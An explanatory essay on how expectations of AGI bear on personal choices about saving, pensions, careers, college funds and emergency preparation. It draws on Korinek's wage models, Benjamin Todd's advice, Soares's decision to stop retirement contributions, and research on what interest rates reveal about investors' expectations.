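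Which future matters most also depends on the decision. For most of Kaufman's decisions, it is the one where AI is no big deal. For emergency supplies, it is one where AI contributes to a disaster that people can survive. *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that preparation is pointless if everyone dies and unnecessary if life goes on as usual, but could help in a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks that AI made possible. It recommends spending perhaps a week and a few hundred pounds on cheap measures that don't depend on predicting the exact disaster, then going back to work on preventing one. The small budget makes this advice sound, since people pay for the supplies whichever future arrives.

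### Whether money would still matter

The table's two zeros are not equally certain. A dead person has no use for savings, but a person in a very rich world might. John-Clark Levin's *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* starts from much the same premise as Kaufman, that the outcome will be very good or very bad, and concludes that people should spend more now. A commenter on the piece objected that $1,000 saved today might be worth a million in 2040, when there could be far better things to buy, but admitted that money might by then be worth nothing.

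The pessimist's answer would change if the reserve had even a small value under abundance. If abundance has a 20% chance, the reserve needs to be worth 1.05 units in that future to break even, barely more than it cost.

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives a more worrying reason to doubt the zero. It argues that once AI can replace workers, societies will have less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power will be harder to dislodge. The essay counts factories and data centres as capital, as well as money, and it is mainly about humanity as a whole, so it doesn't show that a household with six months' pay in the bank would be safe. But it describes a future missing from the table, in which the economy is enormously rich and most people get little of the wealth.

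Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, doubted in a May 2026 interview with the organization that people need to look for work that will still be safe in 40 years. He argued that by then either AI will have caused an existential catastrophe, or society will probably be 100 or 1,000 times richer and will meet people's material needs. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that this assumes somebody has dealt with inequality. Todd replied that ordinary people would be worse off than today only if inequality rose hugely and governments redistributed almost nothing.

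That may be right, but wages could fall before governments agree on how to replace them, and people would need other money to live on in the meantime. Todd's own organisation suggests saving more to depend less on redistribution. Anyone who gives this future even a modest probability has a stronger reason to save than the table shows.

### Preparing for AGI

Todd has also given the most detailed advice on personal preparation. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, recommended:

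- getting to know people who follow AI closely
- saving a lot in case wages collapse, and considering long-term debt at a fixed rate
- becoming a citizen of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI, such as the United States or a close ally
- having somewhere safe to go outside the big cities, and a community there
- building up the mental strength to cope with upheaval
- putting first any goals that have to happen before an intelligence explosion, such as emigrating

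He presented these steps as useful even if AGI is a long way off. That is true of savings and well-informed friends, which require little sacrifice and help in most futures. But a second citizenship can take years and a move to another continent, and a house in the country may mean decades of long commutes if no upheaval comes. Under the rule, these two steps are worthwhile only at a much higher probability of upheaval. He also went further on fixed-rate debt than Mowshowitz, who accepted a mortgage and little else.

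The advice on work in 80,000 Hours' 2025 guide rests on the idea that automation often raises wages before it lowers them. When American banks introduced cash machines, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers grew for about two decades until online banking reduced it. If AI follows this pattern, someone who leaves an office job at the first sign of automation could miss the job's best years.

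The guide therefore recommends skills that become more valuable as AI spreads, such as managing people and using AI to solve real problems. It advises against long training and routine office work, and suggests saving more and investing in mental health. In 2026, Todd added that a student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber, because the pay gap is so wide that it could take a long time to close even if plumbers' wages rise and consultants' fall.

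Todd cites a model from Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold, then crash once AI can do every task. If people are still needed for just 1% of tasks, wages in the model keep rising. Households can't tell in advance which case they will face, and Todd says he doesn't know which is more likely.

Arvind Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), presented to a conference of AI researchers in July, argues that people who expect AI to replace everything they do within a few years may be right to build wealth as fast as they can, while people who expect it to amplify their abilities should build skills and judgement. Narayanan holds the second view, and thinks no single achievement in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Someone who can't decide between the two views can learn to use AI well in a job that pays enough to save, which is roughly Todd's advice.

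### Work that could change the odds

The rule for private choices treats the probabilities as fixed, but people who work on AI safety are trying to change them, so their calculation is different. Suppose someone's career lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a hundred million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 80 lives on average, though it barely changes her own risk of dying. A person who cares about strangers could reasonably give up a lot to do this work, while someone who wants only personal safety would gain almost nothing by changing jobs.

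The estimate could also have the wrong sign. Mowshowitz warned in 2023 that most people who go into AI hoping to help end up making it more capable, which he thought made things worse.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superintelligence would kill everyone, have arranged their working lives around their expectations about AI. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, when he was about 20. Soares left the technology industry in 2014 to work on the problem for a third of his former salary. Both say in *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?* that they don't pay into 401(k)s, the retirement accounts that American employers offer.

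They warn against reading much into that, since their other investments would let them retire tomorrow and live comfortably into old age. They also reject the idea that sincere pessimists would take out huge 30-year loans and never repay them, because no bank would lend to them if they were honest about their plans, and they aren't willing to lie. They don't think the threat of annihilation is a reason to stop living fully. Two of the best-known pessimists have therefore changed their careers completely but their household finances only a little, and a reader without their investments can't safely copy even their choice to skip pension payments.

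For people who want to help, Todd's interview offered a way to choose which future to aim at. He described three scenarios:

- AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows by about 2030.
- Obstacles push automated research back to the early 2030s.
- Progress levels off for decades.

If transformative AI arrived early, the world would be less prepared, so each person's work would count for more. But a student can do little by 2029, whereas someone with ten years' experience in government might be 10 or even 100 times as useful. Todd concluded that people should usually plan for a timeline slightly longer than the shortest, though those with established careers can focus on the shortest.

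Which scenario to aim at depends on age, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the first scenario is 30% likely and the second 40%, and a given amount of work counts three times as much in the first. A student's ability to help is 1 now and would be 10 after some years of experience. Aiming at the first scenario scores 0.3 × 3 × 1 = 0.9, and aiming at the second scores 0.4 × 10 = 4. A senior official's ability is already 10 and would only grow to 12. Her scores are 0.3 × 3 × 10 = 9 and 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so she should act now.

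Six months later, 80,000 Hours was much more insistent. On November 30, 2026, Luisa Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* called on people who think superintelligence may be only a year or two away to switch to AI safety. She had previously tended to say "maybe" when such people asked her whether to switch. She now thought that within 12 to 18 months AI companies could pass a point after which nobody could control or switch off their models. Rodriguez would have liked to spend the next year in a normal job with normal hours, thinking about a second child, but she decided against it because she couldn't live with herself if this turned out to be the last year she could help.

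Rodriguez acknowledges that there may be more time. Her advice is easier to defend for one year than it would be for ten. An accountant who takes a year's leave to run the finances of a safety organisation can return to her firm if nothing drastic happens in 2027. If she has to resign and spend her savings, she gives up much more, and she may not get one of these jobs, many of which Todd says are very competitive.

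### Ignoring the forecasts

Alberto Romero (2026), who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, advises people to stop reading anyone whose whole identity is thinking about 2030. He thinks such writers can't help readers because "plan for AGI" gives people nothing definite to do, but he doesn't claim that they are wrong. He says the best of the standard advice amounts to the habits of any conscientious middle-class adult, such as saving money, staying healthy and being kind to the neighbours.

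Much of the essay is a joke, but it also argues that some choices don't require a forecast. Romero wants a house whether or not AGI arrives, and would still want one if the economy grew by 25% a year for a decade. The same goes for friendships, cooking and knowing how a fuse box works. In an earlier post, *How to Draft a Low-Cost AGI-Proof Plan*, he was more favorable to planning. He recommended writing a plan down in case it was needed, but warned readers against anything rash, such as cashing out all their savings.

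The rule supports him up to a point. A forecast is useful to a household only if it could change a decision. The cash reserve is worth building if the probability is above about 13%, and the moderate's estimate starts at 60%. If a gloomy month of AI news lowers her estimate to 45%, the reserve is still worth building. The news could matter a lot for a choice closer to the line, such as starting eight years of training.

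Romero is less convincing when he says there is no "in-between". He expects money either to become worthless or to reach everyone through a tax on robots, because no system could survive if its whole population lost its stake in it. An unfair system may well collapse eventually, but people would still have to live through the years before it does. Ruling out slow disruption also undermines Romero's own advice to save money. If the moderate split that scenario's 40% equally between catastrophe and abundance, the reserve would score 0.2 × 3 − 1 = −0.4, and the advice would fail.

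### A doctor who hedged

A recently qualified doctor in India described a plan for those years in reply to *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?*, a question posted on LessWrong in about 2022. When he entered medical school, he expected AGI in the 2040s or 2050s, but he worried more that AI would put even skilled professionals out of work in the 2030s. He was glad he had chosen medicine because he thought machines would take over medicine relatively late.

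Within medicine, he wanted to avoid radiology, where AI was learning to read images, and surgery, where robots were improving. He saw psychiatry as safer because patients value human contact, though he didn't say he had gone into it. He also ruled out specialist training that would take more than ten years.

The rest of his plan was to save money and leave India. He feared that India lacked the money to buy the products of automation and the factories to make them, and that it would become unstable once its cheap labour lost its value. He hoped to become a citizen of a rich country within seven years, before it stopped accepting newcomers, so that it would have some obligation to support him. His family could then follow.

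By the time he wrote, he no longer expected this future. He thought mass unemployment would last only a few years before superhuman AI either fixed everything or killed everyone, and that he would more likely than not be dead by his forties. He kept the plan because he could do nothing about the other outcomes. He didn't know enough mathematics for safety research, and his donations seemed trivial next to those of large donors.

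This is Kaufman's argument applied to a poorer country, and it can hold even after accounting for the drawbacks of emigrating. Suppose the doctor gave slow disruption a 30% chance, and moving meant a loss of 3 units in any future but a benefit of 15 in that one. His expected gain would be 0.3 × 15 − 3 = 1.5 units, and it would stay positive as long as the probability was above 20%. Higher pay abroad would also partly compensate him if AI changed little.

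His predictions about medicine look less reliable than his decision to hedge. He avoided radiology, but according to Todd, the number of American radiologists has risen and they earn around $500,000 a year, because they spend only about a third of their time on images. The job he thought safe now faces competition from therapy chatbots, which 80,000 Hours noted in 2025 were among the most popular uses of AI. Both trends could reverse. The plan also depends on disruption being slow enough to leave him seven years, which he admitted was already optimistic.

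### With and without superintelligence in 2027

By November 2026 Mowshowitz thought there might be much less time than that. In 2023 he had considered it plausible that AI would change little within a lifetime, but he now wrote that anyone who saw no real chance of superintelligence in 2027 was clearly mistaken. He rejected plans that need more time than 2027 allows, as well as plans that rely on the crucial events happening in 2027 and have no fallback if they come later.

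He was thinking of plans for making AI safe at least as much as household plans, but the test works for both. The accountant on a year's leave passes if she keeps her right to return and enough money to live on in 2028. She would fail if she sold her flat to pay for the year, or if she decided to put off helping until 2030, after one more promotion.

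## Anton Korinek's economic scenarios and his family's choices

The economist Anton Korinek has modelled what AGI could do to wages, and his family has made decisions based on the belief that AGI is coming. He studied financial crises until 2015, when he became a father and turned to the economics of AI. He is a professor at the University of Virginia and now also leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, according to *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026).

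Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, described the three futures that Convergence Analysis used in its nine-scenario grid:

- **Business as usual:** AI automates some mental work, and the people it displaces move into jobs that are, on average, more productive.
- **AGI in 20 years:** by about 2043 AI can do all human work, and labour loses its value.
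- **AGI in five years:** the same happens by about 2028.

The two dates came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away. Korinek thought each scenario was more than 10% likely. He repeated this in October 2024, in slides published as JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), but by then his fast scenario put AGI three to five years away. These minimums are consistent with any probability from 10% to 80% for the fast scenario.

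Korinek advised governments to prepare for several scenarios at once, as an investor diversifies a portfolio. He wanted them to check how well taxes, safety nets and financial rules would work in each scenario, and to reform whatever would fail. They could, for example, introduce a small basic income that they could raise quickly if wages fell. To tell which scenario was unfolding, he wanted them to track AI's test scores, investment in AI, its adoption by firms, and eventually productivity and jobs.

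### Automation against capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the full model behind the scenarios' wage paths. The model divides work into a huge number of small tasks. Teaching economics, for instance, includes recalling theories, planning a lecture and understanding a student's question. The model orders tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet needs very little, while walking over rough ground needs a lot, though people find it easy. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold of computation, only people can do the rest, and the threshold keeps rising. AGI here means that machines can do every human task, a stricter definition than usual.

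The economy needs all the tasks, and more of one is a poor substitute for another. When machines take over the easy tasks, output becomes limited by the tasks that still need people, which raises wages. But displaced workers also crowd into the remaining tasks, which lowers wages. The balance depends on how much capital there is, meaning machines, computers, factories and so on. Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour, measured so that one unit of either does the same work on an automated task. Labour earns more than capital as long as

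*K*/*L* > Φ/(1 − Φ).

In Korinek and Suh's model, a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work unless there is enough capital per unit of labour. They start with machines able to do 61% of tasks, which requires at least 1.6 units of capital per unit of labour. The minimum rises to 9 units at 90% and 99 units at 99%, and no amount is enough at 100%.

With one unit of labour and the paper's other settings, the wage while labour is scarce is

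*w* = 0.5(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/*K* + (1 − Φ)²]².

The table applies this to the paper's starting capital of 4.6 and to a larger amount. The wage is 0.50 where labour is no longer scarce.

| Tasks machines can do | Wage if capital is 4.6 | Wage if capital is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.11 |
| 70% | 1.17 | 2.33 |
| 80% | 0.62 | 1.85 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If automation went from 61% to 80% overnight, the wage would fall by more than half. If capital grew to 10 while automation made the same increase, the wage would instead rise from 1.40 to 1.85. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

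### Four possible wage paths

Capital accumulation can stay ahead of automation only if some tasks always remain for people. If the brain is a finite computer, human tasks have a maximum difficulty, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save. If there is no maximum, wages can rise forever, but only if automation is slow enough. With the paper's parameter values, it is slow enough if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year.

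Korinek and Suh simulated the three scenarios and added a fourth, in which AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of hard ones remains.

| Run | Tasks left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year, never run out | Output grows about 2% a year and wages keep rising |
| AGI in 20 years | None after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
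| AGI in 5 years | None after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink fast, then slowly | Wages collapse early and start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse, the wage is 0.50, 64% below its starting level. Economic growth in the two AGI runs settles at 18% a year. In the five-year run, the share of tasks machines can do rises by about 8 percentage points a year. If capital stayed at 4.6, labour would stop being scarce after 2.7 years, when machines could do 82% of tasks. Investment delays the collapse only slightly, to about three years in the simulation.

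The fourth run is the one where a household's savings would matter most, because wages stay low for about six years and then recover.

### How other assumptions change the result

Korinek and Suh show that fairly small changes to the model can reverse its conclusions. If 10% of income goes to a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so fast that wages soar along with output. Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, or slow automation. A slowdown from year 14 of the 20-year run would keep wages growing, but the economy would eventually produce only a small fraction of its potential output.

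Other economists emphasise that the model leaves out the delay between a machine becoming able to do a task and firms using it. Korinek's own caveats in 2023 included regulation, chip shortages and slow-moving organisations. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that such weak links would limit growth everywhere. For example, AI might invent any number of cancer drugs, but each would still need years of trials. Garicano expects a change as large as the Industrial Revolution, but he had not yet seen work for translators or programmers collapse.

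Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, argued in Patel's *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that he expects human labor to stay scarce where customers value having a person do the work. This fits the model well, since such work is a task that machines never take over, but people would have to want enough of it to keep most workers busy.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) presents a model of the United States up to 2030 that includes slow adoption, job searches and unemployment. The model assumes that AI automates only cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios. The table shows changes relative to an economy without AI.

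| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate of cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Even the extreme scenario is far milder than the collapse in the 2024 model, mainly because by 2030 AI has taken over less than half of cognitive work and no physical work. Wages still depend heavily on capital. If its supply responded only weakly to higher returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario would be 9.2% lower than without AI instead of 9.7% higher.

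In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) thinks this newer model is still too gloomy about adjustment. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is about a third larger. Since 0.45 × 1.32 is roughly 0.60, workers as a group earn about as much as they would have without AI. He adds that much of the adjustment happens without anyone retraining, because old accountants retire and young people become nurses instead. Electricians would be a better example than nurses, since the model counts health professionals as cognitive workers. This generational turnover will have little effect by 2030, as Tabarrok admits, but it matters more over ten years, the relevant period for a child now at primary school.

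Neither model establishes how fast AI will improve. The 2026 model leaves out much of the feedback by which AI could speed up its own development. In other recent work, Korinek and his co-authors found that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within as little as three years.

### What the Korineks decided

In May 2023, seven months before the IMF article, Korinek and his wife Sharon, whose children were 8 and 6, spoke to the American radio programme Marketplace. According to its story *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution*, the couple expected AI to become smarter than most people and thought it absurd to open a 529 plan, a tax-favoured account for education costs. "Our kids aren't going to college," Sharon said, adding that she had argued about it many times.

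She described herself as frugal, but they had decided to take an extra, very expensive holiday that year, which they could afford partly because they weren't saving for college. She had done the work of a chief financial officer for private companies. She had not gone back to an office job because she didn't see the point, and her husband agreed.

Korinek sounded less definite in a September 2025 interview with the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond (Sablik, *Anton Korinek*, 2025). He said that he and his wife strongly doubted their children would be able to finish college at about 22 and then start a career, and that they wanted them to be happy people and good citizens first and good workers second. He was about to help teach an AI course at the children's primary school. Because the future was uncertain, he wanted education to prepare children for several scenarios. He did not say whether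 the family had begun to save for college.

### College and the savings for it

The older child, born in 2015, will turn 18 in 2033 and could graduate in 2037. In the five-year scenario, AI can do all human work long before then, so a degree won't lead to a well-paid job. The 20-year scenario is hardly better, because labour's share of income starts to fall rapidly around year 14, which is 2037 if the count starts in 2023. The couple's doubts about college as a route to work therefore follow from two of the three scenarios, though people also go to college to learn and make friends.

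Their decision not to save is harder to derive from the model. When wages collapse, income shifts to the owners of capital. With the paper's settings, the yearly return on capital after depreciation rises from about 6% to 40%, and the household builds up capital before full automation arrives. It would be unwise to count on 40%, and in the extreme scenario of 2026 the return rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%. But in both models, a family that expects to lose its wages has a reason to own more assets. Spending more now makes more sense if research accelerates and makes everyone rich, or if the family expects a catastrophe, which neither model includes.

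A 529 plan may still be the wrong place for the money. Parents who withdraw it for anything other than education generally owe income tax and a 10% penalty on the gains. An ordinary investment account has no such penalty, and could pay for college under business as usual or for food and rent during a period of automation.

Under business as usual, the family would regret saving nothing. Katz (2025) writes in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that pay gaps between workers with and without degrees have been a main cause of rising American wage inequality since 1980, and that this inequality is still high by historical standards. Vasilenko (2023), in *Risky College Savings, College Attendance, and Student Debt*, puts the average 529 balance for children aged 16 and 17 at about $46,620, a little more than four years of in-state tuition at a public college.

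They can still catch up by saving more each month. If savings grow by 5% a year, reaching $46,620 takes about $300 a month over ten years, or $465 a month over the roughly seven years before the older child could start. The delay adds about $3,000 to the total they would have to save. That would be a problem for a family that could spare $300 a month but not $465, though a professor's household can probably manage the difference more easily than most.

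### The holiday and the office job

The family can't get the holiday money back, but they enjoyed the trip whichever scenario comes true. Under business as usual, they would regret one expensive holiday only slightly, but they would regret making a habit of them more.

Sharon Korinek's decision to give up her job fits the five-year scenario least well. Wages in that scenario hold up for about three years before they collapse, so someone who wants money for later would do better to earn it before then. Her decision makes more sense if the job's main reward was a distant promotion, or if she valued time at home more than the pay. She may also have had reasons she didn't share with Marketplace.

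The collapse has not happened so far. In August, McCrory (2026) reported in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that AI had not raised American unemployment, although one in five companies was using it. Korinek told Cole that AI was not yet visible in economy-wide figures. Someone who went back to finance in mid-2023 could have earned more than three years' pay by now. Even in the extreme scenario of 2026, about four in five cognitive workers still have jobs in 2030.

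It is also the hardest of the family's choices to undo. They could open an investment account this week, but under the business-as-usual scenario, a finance executive who has been away for years may have to accept a more junior post and can't recover the pay she missed.

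## Retirement saving and investment

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has become the standard example of someone who stopped saving because of AI. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), an article in The Atlantic, reported that Soares put nothing into his 401(k) because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason, saying he expected everything to be fully automated by the time he could draw on retirement savings, if people were still around at all.

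Soares repeated this in October 2026 in an interview with The Atlantic's chief executive. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) reports that he still has a retirement account from his time at Google but hasn't paid into it for a decade. He puts the chance of AI ending humanity above 50%, according to *Ex-Google engineer quit saving for retirement over AI fears* (Esposito, 2026).

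Suppose that a decade ago, six years before ChatGPT, someone on an ordinary salary had copied Soares and begun spending the $5,000 a year they would otherwise have put into a pension. Assuming a return of 5% above inflation, they would now have about $63,000 less. Soares didn't take that risk himself, since he has the other investments that he and Yudkowsky mentioned.

Less prominent people have made smaller changes. Around 2022, members of the Effective Altruism Forum described how expecting transformative AI sooner had affected them. One had opted out of workplace pension schemes. Another had aimed to save 70% of their income but was now happy with 30% to 50%, because they thought their saving rate would hardly matter if transformative AI came within ten years. A third was still saving for retirement but spending more freely.

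A later post on the same forum describes a party in London in 2022, where an alignment researcher said that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. The writer began to wonder about paying in less too. Several people replied that they still paid into their pensions, and one suggested that anyone working to prevent a catastrophe could think of the pension as a performance bonus.

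An Australian commenter replied that they regretted every dollar in their retirement fund. Google and OpenAI had just released new models, which the commenter said had shortened the tail of late dates in their AGI forecast more than they had moved the median. The tail is the right part of the forecast to use for a pension, because someone who retires in 2060 needs to know how likely it is that savings will still matter then, which a median of 2030 or 2035 doesn't show.

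### How far a bleak forecast should cut saving

Extra savings add nothing under extinction or abundance, so both contribute zero to the sum over futures described earlier. The saver therefore only needs to estimate *q*, the probability that savings will be useful.

A simple model shows how much *q* matters. A woman earns an income of 1 while she works, saves a share *s* of it, and lives on *s* when she retires. Savings earn no interest, she is not impatient, and she has no other retirement income. Her relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to her, is 2. This means that if her spending doubles, one more pound is worth only a quarter as much to her. She chooses *s* to make

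−1/(1 − *s*) − *q*/*s*

as large as possible. At the best choice, the last pound she saves is worth as much as the last pound she spends, so 1/(1 − *s*)² = *q*/*s*², which gives

*s* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*).

A hypothetical saver puts away 50% of her income if her savings are certain to be useful. If there is a 50% chance that extinction or abundance will make them useless, she saves 41%. Even at 90% she saves 24%, because having almost no money in old age would be so bad that a 10% chance of it justifies saving a good deal.

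The forum member who went from saving 70% of their income to between 30% and 50% cut their saving by more than this. The woman in the model would cut hers by the same proportion only if she thought there was at least a 69% chance that her savings would be useless. But people who save 70% of their income usually want to retire early or give a lot away, and someone who saves 30% still saves a much larger share than most households.

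A saver may find it easier to think in terms of a hazard rate, here the yearly chance of an event that makes savings useless. Small yearly chances add up over a working life:

| Chance per year | No event in 10 years | No event in 30 years | Share she saves if she retires in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 46% |
| 3% | 74% | 40% | 39% |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | 17% |

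So a 55-year-old and a 35-year-old can agree about AI and still have good reason to save differently. The table uses a constant annual risk for 30 years, but few AI scenarios have one. If the risk is 10% a year for five years and then disappears, because people either solve the problem or stop building such systems, she has a 59% chance of getting through and should save 43%.

Other retirement income changes the answer more than most people's views on AI do. If she will receive *b* from a state pension or from money she already has, the best saving rate becomes

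*s* = (√*q* − *b*) / (1 + √*q*),

or zero if that is negative. With a state pension worth 30% of her pay, she would save 35% in a world without AI, 24% if there is a 50% chance that savings will be useless, and only 1% if the chance is 90%.

This also helps explain why Soares stopped making retirement contributions. Suppose someone's existing wealth would already provide three-quarters of their working income in retirement. Without AI, they would save another 12.5%, but if they put the chance of extinction at 50%, they should save nothing more. His decision follows from both his beliefs and his investments, so a reader who shares only his beliefs would get a different answer.

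### Matched contributions and money within reach

The model leaves out the matching contributions that employers often make. Suppose an American worker puts $1,000 into a 401(k) and her employer adds $1,000. If she leaves the job and withdraws the money before she is 59½, she will usually owe a 10% penalty as well as income tax. That leaves $1,800 before income tax, compared with $1,000 if she had taken her contribution as pay. Some employers take back their share if a worker leaves within a few years, but otherwise even someone who expects AGI in 2030 has good reason to accept the match.

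British savers get a similar deal but can't withdraw their money as easily. In the standard minimum arrangement, a worker contributes 4% of qualifying pay, tax relief adds 1% and the employer adds 3%, so her money doubles. That makes up for a 50% chance that the money will be useless, assuming a pound is worth as much to her later as now and ignoring tax on the pension. But she normally can't withdraw it until she is 55, or 57 from 2028, so someone who is 30 now would have to wait until 2053. If the London researcher's colleagues kept making the minimum contributions, they kept the part of their pension saving that was easiest to justify.

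Tax rules can also make a retirement account better than an ordinary one for someone with short AI timelines. Americans pay tax on money before putting it into a Roth account, but owe none on the gains if they wait until retirement to withdraw them. They can withdraw their contributions to a Roth IRA at any time. One forum member argued that a Roth IRA is therefore better than a taxable account even for someone certain that the world will end by 2030. That person wouldn't benefit from the tax break but would lose nothing by using the account, and anyone less certain could gain a lot.

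A reply to the post about the London party added that American retirement accounts are largely safe from creditors in bankruptcy, and that officials often don't count them when deciding who qualifies for public assistance. Both protections would be most useful to someone who loses her job to AI and can't find another.

Falling wages could reverse the case for saving less. In Korinek and Suh's model, income moves from workers to owners of capital when machines can do most of the work. Governments that rely on taxing wages might then struggle to pay pensions. The woman in the earlier example, whose state pension is worth 30% of her pay, would save 35% in a world without AI. If she now thinks there is a 50% chance that her savings will be useless, a 25% chance of an ordinary retirement, and a 25% chance that her savings matter but the state pension has gone, her best saving rate is 36%. It is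 higher because the danger of being poor in an automated economy slightly outweighs the chance that she won't need the money.

### Eighty per cent or nothing

Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, takes that danger to its limit. In the model, transformative AI replaces all human workers on the day it arrives and productivity starts to grow by 30% a year. The wages that people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. How much of this AI labour a household gets depends on its wealth on that day, in proportion to

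(own wealth / average wealth)^λ.

If λ is 0, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If λ is 1, a household with twice as much wealth gets twice as much, and if λ is 2, it gets four times as much. Maresca takes the probable arrival dates from Metaculus and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy.

When λ is 1, households initially save about 80% of economic output. They face a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which each saves to get ahead of the others, but because all of them do, their shares stay the same and they give up a lot of consumption for no gain. When λ is 0, households don't compete in this way. They save less than they would without AI and draw down their existing wealth for the first 5 to 12 years, because they expect to be much richer later.

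Elon Musk has said that saving for retirement in 10 or 20 years "won't matter", because AI will provide a universal income of whatever people want. The Daily Upside's *3 Big Ways AI Can Smooth Your Road to Retirement* notes that most financial professionals disagree. These professionals earn their living from people who save. Musk's future is close to Maresca's with λ at 0, where each household is given its share, so Musk and Maresca disagree more about politics and ownership than about technology. A saver who sides with Musk relies on governments or AI companies to share the wealth, and has very little power to make them share it.

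Maresca calls the 80% figure extreme and expects real households to respond less. The households in his model are identical, all believe the forecasts, and face no risk of extinction. In reality few people save with AI in mind, so someone who did would gain relative to everyone else, at least if λ is near 1. A higher λ hurts small savers. If λ is 2, a household with a tenth of the average wealth gets about a hundredth of the average share, and doubling its savings would raise that to only about 4% of the average. If the richest took nearly everything, Musk would be right that ordinary saving hardly matters, but the reason would be that small savers get almost nothing whether they save or not.

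### What interest rates reveal about other people's timelines

If many investors expected AI either to make them far richer or to kill them, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should be higher. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a forum post in early 2023, which became a paper later that year, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years want to spend some of that wealth now, so they save less or borrow. People who expect to be dead by then also save less. In both cases fewer people are willing to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

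The standard formula for this is roughly

*r* = impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (relative risk aversion × expected growth).

If impatience is 1%, risk aversion is 1 and growth is 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. A 3% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 6%, while growth of 10% with no chance of extinction raises it to 11%. Share prices are much harder to interpret because growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and extinction would eliminate them.

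Chow and colleagues found that in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real interest rates had tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar connection between expected growth and real rates using inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Real rates for 30 to 50 years were low when they wrote the forum post, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or the markets were badly underestimating it.

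Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that growth also brings new and better goods. If a dollar in 2045 can buy a cure for ageing, people may want to save more for 2045, which would push interest rates down. *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates*, a forum post, makes the same objection. A commenter there replied that new goods have historically slowed the fall in the value of extra spending but not reversed it. On this view, low rates are still evidence, though weaker, that most investors don't expect AGI soon.

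Maresca raises a stronger objection in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, some households live on wages and can't buy shares. When they see automation coming, they rush to put money into the safest assets, and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. The Breakdown's *AI could send interest rates higher* quotes Maresca as saying that his two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". Since his models give rates from about 0% to 16%, the rate alone isn't enough to tell what investors believe.

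Evidence from bond markets fits the original argument just as poorly. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

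In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release lowered either investors' forecast of annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. Either seems an odd response to good news about AI. Andrews and Farboodi say their data can't rule out other explanations, including Maresca's, but they think the market movements suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously.

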